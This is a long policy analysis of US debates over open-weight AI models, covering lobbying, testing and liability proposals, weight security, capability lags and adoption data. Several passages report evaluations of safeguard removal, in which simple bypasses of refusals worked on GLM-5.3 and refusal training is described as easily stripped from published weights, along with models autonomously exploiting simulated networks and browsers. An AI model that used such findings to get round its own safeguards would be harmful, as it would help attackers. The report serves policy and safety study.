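OpenAI and Anthropic do have a lot to gain from limits on free rivals, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that both are preparing to sell shares to the public. The New York Times reported that they were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. OpenAI had signed the industry letter in favor of open weights, so if the report is right, its public support was at best incomplete. Anthropic could have lobbied for restrictions short of a ban without contradicting Amodei's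 statement, but the lobbying would still be a good reason to read that statement more skeptically.

Their opponents have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, and Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thinks the fight is mostly about money and market power, with security added on, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

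Mandatory testing is one of the companies' proposals that also appeals to people who don't sell models, so the case for it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. MacCarthy supports it, and *Beyond the Binary* would make release depend on much the same kind of evidence. The Just Security essay accuses Anthropic of trying to eliminate its open competitors indirectly, yet endorses the company's testing proposal.

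Action against Chinese companies for distillation gets less independent support. The same essay calls the allegations against Moonshot unproven and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. The essay says companies should take intellectual property complaints to the International Trade Commission, which handles unfair imports, instead of asking for national security powers. The accusing companies' commercial interest is also most obvious here, since the developers they accuse are undercutting their prices.

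Even a fair testing rule could favor companies with closed models, because they can still fix faults after launch. Amodei's exemptions for small companies would reduce this advantage, but a startup with little revenue could then publish a near-frontier model just as dangerous as one from a large company. An exemption based on a model's capability would avoid this, but some small companies would then have to pay for expensive tests.

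Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without making them wait for approval. But a startup could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, an American court might be unable to collect from a Chinese developer, and victims would have to show that the developer was responsible for a model someone else had altered. Liability would therefore work better for ordinary harms than for the rare disasters that most worry safety advocates. Sacks is less worried about such disasters, and called the current fear of AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

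### Safer American open models

Simon Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that banning open models would be a big mistake. The world will use them whatever the US government does, and after a ban, China would supply everyone. He wants the United States to develop ways of removing dangerous capabilities from open models, and guardrails that users can't easily strip out. The country has the researchers to do this and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. New American releases would spread these methods to other countries. He compares sharing them with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

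Hedlin also argues that having frontier open models would help the United States negotiate a safety agreement on such models with China. If the United States had none, the agreement would restrict only China, which might see the proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. If both countries published frontier models, each would have something comparable to give up.

He suggests three ways to get there:

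- **An advance market commitment.** The government would promise to pay any American developer whose open model met set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars.
- **Government purchasing.** Agencies that need to customize models or run them on their own machines would prefer secure American open models. This would build on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.
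- **Distillation rights.** Closed companies would sell American open developers permission to train on their models' outputs.

The Action Plan encourages open models regardless of whether they are safe. The advance market commitment would pay only developers who meet its safety standard, although others could still publish anything. The program would need to be large, because a few million dollars would not change the plans of a company with a near-frontier model.

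The standards for performance and safety could conflict. Paying for frontier performance would encourage companies to publish models they might otherwise have kept private, and distillation rights would help weaker developers catch up. If the subsidized models were better than the best foreign open ones, they would also give adversaries new capabilities. That would be acceptable only if the developer had removed the dangerous capabilities and users could not restore them. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues described the available methods for doing this as promising but early-stage.

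Hedlin's plan would reduce misuse only if Chinese developers also adopted the American methods, because an attacker could otherwise choose a less safe Chinese model. The nuclear comparison is only moderately encouraging, because the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to want safer reactors. An accident would happen on its own territory, whereas many of the victims of a misused Chinese model would be in other countries. A Chinese developer might still adopt safeguards that were easy to add or that Beijing required.

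Officials who cared only about market share could support nearly all of this program, because it would produce more competitive American open models. They would disagree with Hedlin about whether to fund a model that met the performance standard but failed the safety one.

### Keeping the most dangerous weights private

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the theft of model weights with their publication more directly than most critics of US policy do. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They write that theft by a rival superpower is concerning, but that publishing weights capable of helping make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat". They think terrorists are much more likely than states to create biological weapons, and publication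 would give terrorists the weights.

That is close to the first step of the argument that US policy is about market share, but it applies only to models with such dangerous capabilities. The three men think dual-use technology should spread widely when it helps defenders more than attackers, and they do not want to keep every frontier model private.

Their case therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Like Amodei, they expect attackers to have the advantage in biology. They say much the same about power grids and water systems, which often run old software. Operators may be unable to stop a system to install a fix, or the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business. Chrome, by contrast, gets frequent updates, so a strong open model might make web browsers safer but water plants less safe.

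*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals agreeing to limit a shared threat. Amodei would use tests to decide whether a particular model is safe to publish, whereas a treaty would set the limit in advance. The positions are close in practice, since any treaty would also need tests to show which models had reached that limit.

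Some AI systems were already close to the limit in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reported that some without biological safeguards were beating experts on numerous virology benchmarks. Answering questions well is not the same as being able to make a virus, so negotiators would have to decide which tests counted. A limit based on benchmarks would cover models that companies had already built, but if negotiators waited for evidence of practical ability, someone might publish a model with that ability first.

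Withholding strong models also concentrates power. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". If nobody publishes the strongest models, a few companies decide who can use them, and the governments that regulate those companies can overrule them. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which it could not have done if foreign users had already downloaded the model. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the restriction helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost.

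Safety advocates and AI companies have several answers. Amodei says open models only partly solve the problem, because people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them. Lehane says public rules and independent checks would take power away from laboratories that now mostly set their own rules. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world may never get direct access to some models, but think this might still be the safest course.

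None of these answers would let a British hospital keep using a frontier model after Washington had told the company to end the hospital's access. The hospital could run a weaker open model, which might be good enough, but would become a worse substitute if open models fell further behind. This drawback of keeping weights private is easier to justify for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic than for one that is merely better at writing software.

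### Accepting the government's help with security

A safety advocate who believes that the government mostly wants to beat China or sell American products might still support its work on security, because a company that can't guard its weights can't choose to withhold them. A danger threshold is of little use if a thief can take the models above it, and tests can't prevent a release if someone has already put the weights online. The thief might be an employee. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that some people inside AI companies may want to release weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology.

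This is more a working assumption behind joint projects than the doctrine of a particular school. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 task force gives safety reasons for very strong security, while the IFP essay calls for the same level mainly to serve America's strategic interest. An engineer designing a secure server for model weights can work with people who hold either view without deciding who is right.

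The argument is sound on theft, but it is weaker on what kind of security to build, what else the allies want, and what happens when a company publishes the model it has been guarding.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that more security is not always better. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. They say trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They also say that at most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

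They also think such security could be dangerous. In their view, great powers can deter one another from racing to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI if each can spy on and sabotage the others' projects. A rival that could no longer spy on an American project might attack its data centers out of fear. Even if this theory of deterrence is wrong, it shows that people who want nonproliferation may not want the same security as people who want a lead over China. The disagreement is about the most demanding measures, since everyone in this debate wants companies to limit how many employees can copy the weights.

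The allies' other aims appear in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy. It calls for CAISI to test Chinese models regularly and publish the results quickly, at a cost of about $60 million a year. According to the essay, CAISI once tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Safety advocates would gain a lot if an ally could get such results published. The essay also calls for common standards that any model could pass, whether open or closed, American or foreign.

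But the standards would measure a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as its resistance to hacking and jailbreaks. The government would use the results to justify barring American companies from hosting some Chinese models, and would separately try to hold back China's AI developers. American models would meet the standards mainly because customers and federal contracts required it. The essay doesn't propose a power to stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

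The table shows what each motive would imply on its own.

| Measure | Ally who wants a lead over China | Ally who wants market share |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights | Support, above all against Chinese intelligence | Support, as protection of property |
| Stopping distillation | Support, especially against Chinese developers | Support, especially against cheaper competitors |
| Blocking a dangerous American release | Support only while it would help China catch up | Oppose, unless a disaster would scare off customers |
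| Sharing safety methods with China | Oppose, if they would also make Chinese models more useful | Accept, if it costs few sales |

An advocate who joins such an alliance can therefore expect help until a company wants to publish its model weights. The alliance can continue after that, but it no longer protects her main interest.

Commey's model helps show how much protection publication would undo. In the model, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ, initially 0.95 a year, which is the sum of the rates for separate routes. If, for illustration, theft accounts for 0.30 of this, distillation for 0.25 and foreign open releases for 0.40, perfect security would eliminate theft and reduce λ to 0.65. The average wait, 1/λ, would rise from 1.05 years to 1.54, a gain of almost six months.

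If the company publishes the model after nine months, nobody waits longer than that, and the average wait becomes (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ, where τ is the time until publication in years. Without the threat of theft, the average adversary would wait 0.59 years instead of 0.54. The gain from perfect security falls from almost six months to about three weeks.

Foreign releases can have a similar effect even if the American company never publishes. If foreign substitutes appeared at a rate of two a year, making the average wait six months, perfect security would add less than three weeks to the adversary's wait. An adversary that couldn't steal the model might also put more effort into distilling it, which would make the added delay even shorter.

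These figures apply to sophisticated adversaries. An amateur couldn't have stolen the model anyway, but security still protects against amateurs by preventing a thief, or an employee with strong beliefs, from giving the weights to everyone. That protection also ends once the company publishes the weights itself.

Security can still protect the head start that a staged release gives defenders. In Commey's model, early access gives chosen defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protections before the public release and before adversaries get a substitute. If defenders take six months on average and the release comes after nine, their chance of finishing in time is about 60% when theft is possible and 65% when it isn't. This modest improvement depends on the company giving defenders access as soon as the AI model is ready. If the company uses the nine months only to sell the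 AI model, defenders start work on the day of the release and get no head start.

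## How far open models trail the frontier, and whether their safeguards last

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to eight months, depending on the tester and the task. The leading open models in these tests were all Chinese. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't limit how capable downloadable models can eventually become. Safeguards don't impose a limit either, because a skilled user can remove most of them from published weights.

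### How testers calculate a lag

The simplest way to measure how far an open model trails is to give every model the same tests and find when a closed model first scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as the time between that date and the open model's release. By this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months in June 2026, when it scored 51 on a general index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already reached. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 by then, but the measure doesn't capture the distance to the newest closed model.

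A lag measured on the day an open model is released understates the typical lag, which grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The research organization Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model must have the higher score.

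CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which came out about eight months before it. The evaluation used a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. CAISI applied it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and scored each model on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

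The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had implied a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results and included some that weren't public. On a well-known set of public science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. Epoch AI cautions about its own estimate that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. It adds that companies with closed models sometimes don't release their strongest ones. Both effects would make the true gap longer than four months.

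### Hacking

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best public measurements. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The estimate used two kinds of test.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

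In the other kind of test, a model had to break into a simulated network from start to finish. The best known of these tests, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

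The same model trails the frontier by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long ones. AISI trusts the long-task figure less because it has few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference would matter to a defender, since a human attacker could do the planning and use the model only for the short tasks.

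The lag also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, but with one from December 2025 overall. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding and cyber tasks.

In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier on hacking, so the gap has since narrowed. General capability doesn't show the same trend. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than its figure for 2026.

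### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well below the best closed models and above GLM-5.2:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
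| Building attacks on known browser flaws (overall score) | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Attacks that took full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the top two |

The single complete run is the most awkward result for anybody who wants one number. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to finish that network, in April. Counting from first success to first success, K3 trailed by about three months. But it did once in ten tries what the best closed models did most of the time, and on the most serious kind of browser attack it had no successes at all. An attacker who can afford to fail nine times will care about the first count, and one who gets a single chance before the alarm goes off will care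 about the others. (The simulated network has no alarms and no defenders, and its builders planted a route through it on purpose.)

UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark, so it is much less certain than other models' scores. However, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, is consistent with that score. K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one suite of challenges, but K3 produced no verified solution in a harder suite.

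K3 held its place for only a few weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then compared it with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and found that it could also build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its researchers could cite CAISI's September judgment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

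Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI estimated for that model's predecessor on short tasks, but the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the matching closed models as six to seven months old in late October, which would mean they were released in March or April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for nearly two months by late October, so the lag on the day of release would have been shorter.

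Another Epoch test, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, asks models to reason about photographs of half-built furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months there. Together, the 2026 estimates look like this:

| Tester | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
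| Epoch AI | Best available, September | Spatial reasoning | About 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The estimates vary enough that people can dispute whether an American release trails the best foreign one, and therefore whether it adds any risk beyond what the foreign release already poses.

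### American open models

Few figures cover American open models alone. The clearest are the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, published on August 5, 2025, scored 140.8, slightly below the 142.8 of the company's closed o1 model, which was almost eight months old by then. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, also closed, which scored 150.

Eleven days before gpt-oss came out, the Chinese company Alibaba released a free version of Qwen3 that scored higher, at 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but gpt-oss probably did not raise the general capability of the models anyone could download that month. This is close to the arrangement officials describe, and on this evidence it worked as they say it should.

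The example is a single release from 2025. Epoch's May 2026 data include no overall score for Gemma 4, the open model Google released that April. Tests by Thinking Machines found Inkling no more dangerous than existing open models. Neither case shows what would happen if an American company released the leading open model, as Moonshot and Z.ai both did within two months.

### What a steady lag means when the frontier moves fast

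AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

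If open models stay exactly six months behind, closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long at the faster rate, compared with 1.7 times at the slower rate. The wider gap helps a government that wants a lead over China.

Closed models stay ahead, but open-weight models can do the same things less than a year later, which makes it hard to stop a capability from spreading. At the faster rate, the tasks that open-weight models can complete become nearly six times as long every year.

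In 2026 open models caught up faster than that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3. Tom Uren had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that open models had already closed the gap. He was weeks early, as even K3 could not carry out the most serious browser attacks a month later.

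The delay still had some value, although a theft would have cut it short. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one of them will be able to break into the network in the first half of 2027.

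Open models may not keep trailing by the same amount of time. AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change, and the estimates of general capability from May are getting old. The best closed model in Epoch AI's May data scored 159. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 15-point gain took under seven months, while the previous gain of about 16 points took about 16 months. Open developers would have to speed up a great deal to keep the lag from growing.

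People who don't rent servers have to wait longer for open models that match the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up within a year. The lag for an amateur may therefore be closer to twelve months than to the five that headline figures suggest, but that is still short compared with the time it takes to replace the software in a water plant.

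### What attackers gain from a model that is months old

Testers measure the capability lag with the closed models' safeguards switched off, because they want to know the most a model can do, but ordinary attackers don't have access to that version. Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways of getting around safeguards and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time with GLM-5.3, but never with the protected Claude models. If that is right, the best model an attacker can use for hacking may be the open one, despite its lag. Releasing a leading open model would then add more risk than a comparison of test scores implies.

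Lower prices also add to the risk from open models. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An open model with no new abilities can therefore let someone attack more than 40 times as many targets for the same money, though defenders get the same savings.

Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to develop working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. This weakens the case for giving defenders a head start, because the fixes they publish can help an attacker who has a good enough model.

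It is less clear whether this has caused much harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been more or less fine, and that GLM-5.3 had changed little in its first month. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He still expected existing trouble to accelerate more than he expected a new kind of disaster.

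His caution seems right. More disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and a working browser attack is only one of several steps before anyone loses money. But two months is a short time to judge by, and victims often discover intrusions late.

### Which safeguards survive publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards left are those trained into them, mainly training to refuse certain requests. AISI says this training is often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights, and the safeguards in the open models it evaluated in 2026 did little to stop its testers.

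GLM-5.2 shows why a good refusal record can mislead. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It also resisted every public hijacking attack tested while it was carrying out a user's task. But it never refused in ten attack-building exercises that stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting.

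For marginal risk, then, the useful question is what a model can do after someone has stripped its refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might, and compared them with other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

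Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might raise biological capability slightly, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance what was already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

OpenAI's test is the strongest evidence that a particular American release added little marginal risk, much stronger than a table of refusal rates. But the result may not hold over time, because OpenAI measured only what its own staff could get out of the model in mid-2025.

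The comparison with o3 sets a fixed threshold, while the comparison with other open models sets one that rises whenever a better open model is released. In August 2025, gpt-oss passed the o3 comparison and roughly passed the open-model comparison. Since the release of GLM-5.3, a model that builds complete attacks on software could fail the o3 comparison and still pass the open-model one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

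Developers can also try to make the weights themselves safe, for example by training a finished model to resist later tampering. This approach has a poor record. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. They warned that these defenses are very hard to test and can easily look more durable than they are.

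Another approach is never to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models from scratch. The models were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defenses added after training had withstood.

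This is the most hopeful result so far for the nonproliferation rationale, because the protection doesn't depend on refusals that someone could strip out. A company could publish a filtered model that was excellent at most things but poor in the filtered subject. But the result has serious limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth of Kimi K3's reported size, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge. And 300 million tokens is a modest amount of training for a state or a company, so filtering mainly protects against people with less skill and money.

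Results were less encouraging for specialized biology models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose developers had excluded data on dangerous viruses. In some cases further training quickly restored the missing knowledge, and the models seemed to contain some relevant information even before that training.

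Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. Few customers miss detailed knowledge of pathogens, but a model that doesn't understand how software fails will be a bad programmer, and programming is one of the main things people want from these models. Filtering would therefore be most useful in the field where the lag is least well known. None of the lags above shows how far open models trail in the ability to help someone make a pathogen. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, and CAISI's biology questions tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer, not whether its answers were correct.

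## Whether American open models win users and influence abroad

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and their lead is larger in most later counts of users. Nearly all the money that American businesses spend on models still goes to American companies, but it pays for closed models. Some American open models, mainly medium-sized ones, have a following. It is harder to tell whether giving models away brings either country further sales or political influence.

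### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and grouped them by the country where each developer has its headquarters. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025, days before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

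Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads, nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama. Its small models are especially popular. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything published by six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, the new models people make by adapting a published one. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. A derivative is better evidence of commitment than a download because making one takes work.

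Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A program that fetches a small model every night for an automated test adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. This method probably overstates how much Qwen is used, but it also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand think the trend is real because the other data they examined show the same trend.

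The size of the Chinese lead depends on how it is measured. A Stanford analysis of all downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 gave Chinese developers 17.1% and American ones 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over a later year. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August 2026. That is over three times the six-month total implied by Lambert and Brand's February figure, so either downloads grew very fast or Alibaba counts more kinds of model.

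### Tokens and dollars

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models, records how many tokens each model processes. Among its ten most-used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from early February to the summer, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

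Sriram Krishnan of the White House had suggested measuring the AI race by market share, perhaps in tokens. The United States is losing by that measure on OpenRouter, where Chinese models processed 55% of all tokens across open and closed models in the first week of November 2026. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and its data excludes requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

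The result reverses when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that open models handled 19% of enterprise usage but received only 4% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the result. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, adds that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision makers at American companies in September. Chinese models received 89% of these companies' spending on open models, and Llama, the most popular American family, received 7%. Multiplying these shares by the 4% gives Chinese open models about 3.6% of all model spending and Llama about 0.3%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 95% of spending on models that companies access through their own software.

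Open models account for a small share of spending partly because they are cheap, averaging $0.13 per million tokens compared with $0.70 for closed models. Spending figures can also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, since they pay for hardware and staff but pay the developer nothing.

| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads (Stanford, via The Decoder) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
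| Downloads of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | Total to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| OpenRouter tokens, top ten open models (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 72.7% | At most 27.3% |
| US companies' spending on open models (岳) | September 2026 | 89% | 7% (Llama only) |

Estimates of how many companies use open models at all vary even more. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which draws on Ramp's spending records for American businesses, reports that 5.8% of those that paid for AI in June 2026 used a platform that serves many models. Ramp treats this as a rough proxy for using open or Chinese models. In August, PwC's chief AI engineer said that clients were experimenting with open models but that he did not see use at scale (Kulp 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid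 AI cost crunches*). On the data platform Databricks, the open-weight share of business tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). These figures are compatible if a small number of heavy users account for most of the tokens, as Ramp's data suggest. The median company on a multi-model platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times the median for all businesses that paid for AI.

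There is less evidence from abroad, even though the policy aims to win over other countries. Download counts are worldwide, but they give the developer's nationality, not the downloader's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of developers in eight regions, 79% of whom used open models and 71% closed ones. Open models led in every region except South America and Western Europe, so there is foreign demand for the kind of product Washington wants to promote. The survey also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of deployment tools. If that is right, better American tools might win more users than another American model would.

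Researchers clearly prefer Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at papers that used a single family of models, because a paper that compares a dozen gives little evidence of which one the researchers prefer. Qwen appeared in 22% of these single-family papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and gpt-oss in 0.7%.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Estimates by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), imply that 16% to 24% of the startups pitching to his firm used Chinese open models. He said in The Economist that 80% of those using open models used Chinese ones, and later clarified that only 20% to 30% of applicants used open models, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. The 80% figure is often repeated as if it covered all AI startups, or all developers who use open models.

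Others have since repeated Casado's 80% estimate without its context. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* applies it to all "developers building with open source tools". Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* also drops the condition about open models, and so overstates the estimate at least threefold. a16z's claim may have become roughly true anyway. Menlo's 89% is higher, though it measures companies' spending rather than the number of developers.

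### American releases since gpt-oss

Most of the main American open models are company products. The exception is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family, which is partly publicly funded.

| Developer | Open models | Who pays | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI | 79 million by March 2026 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron family, including Nemotron 3 Super in early 2026 | Nvidia | 30.7 million, August 2025 to March 2026 |
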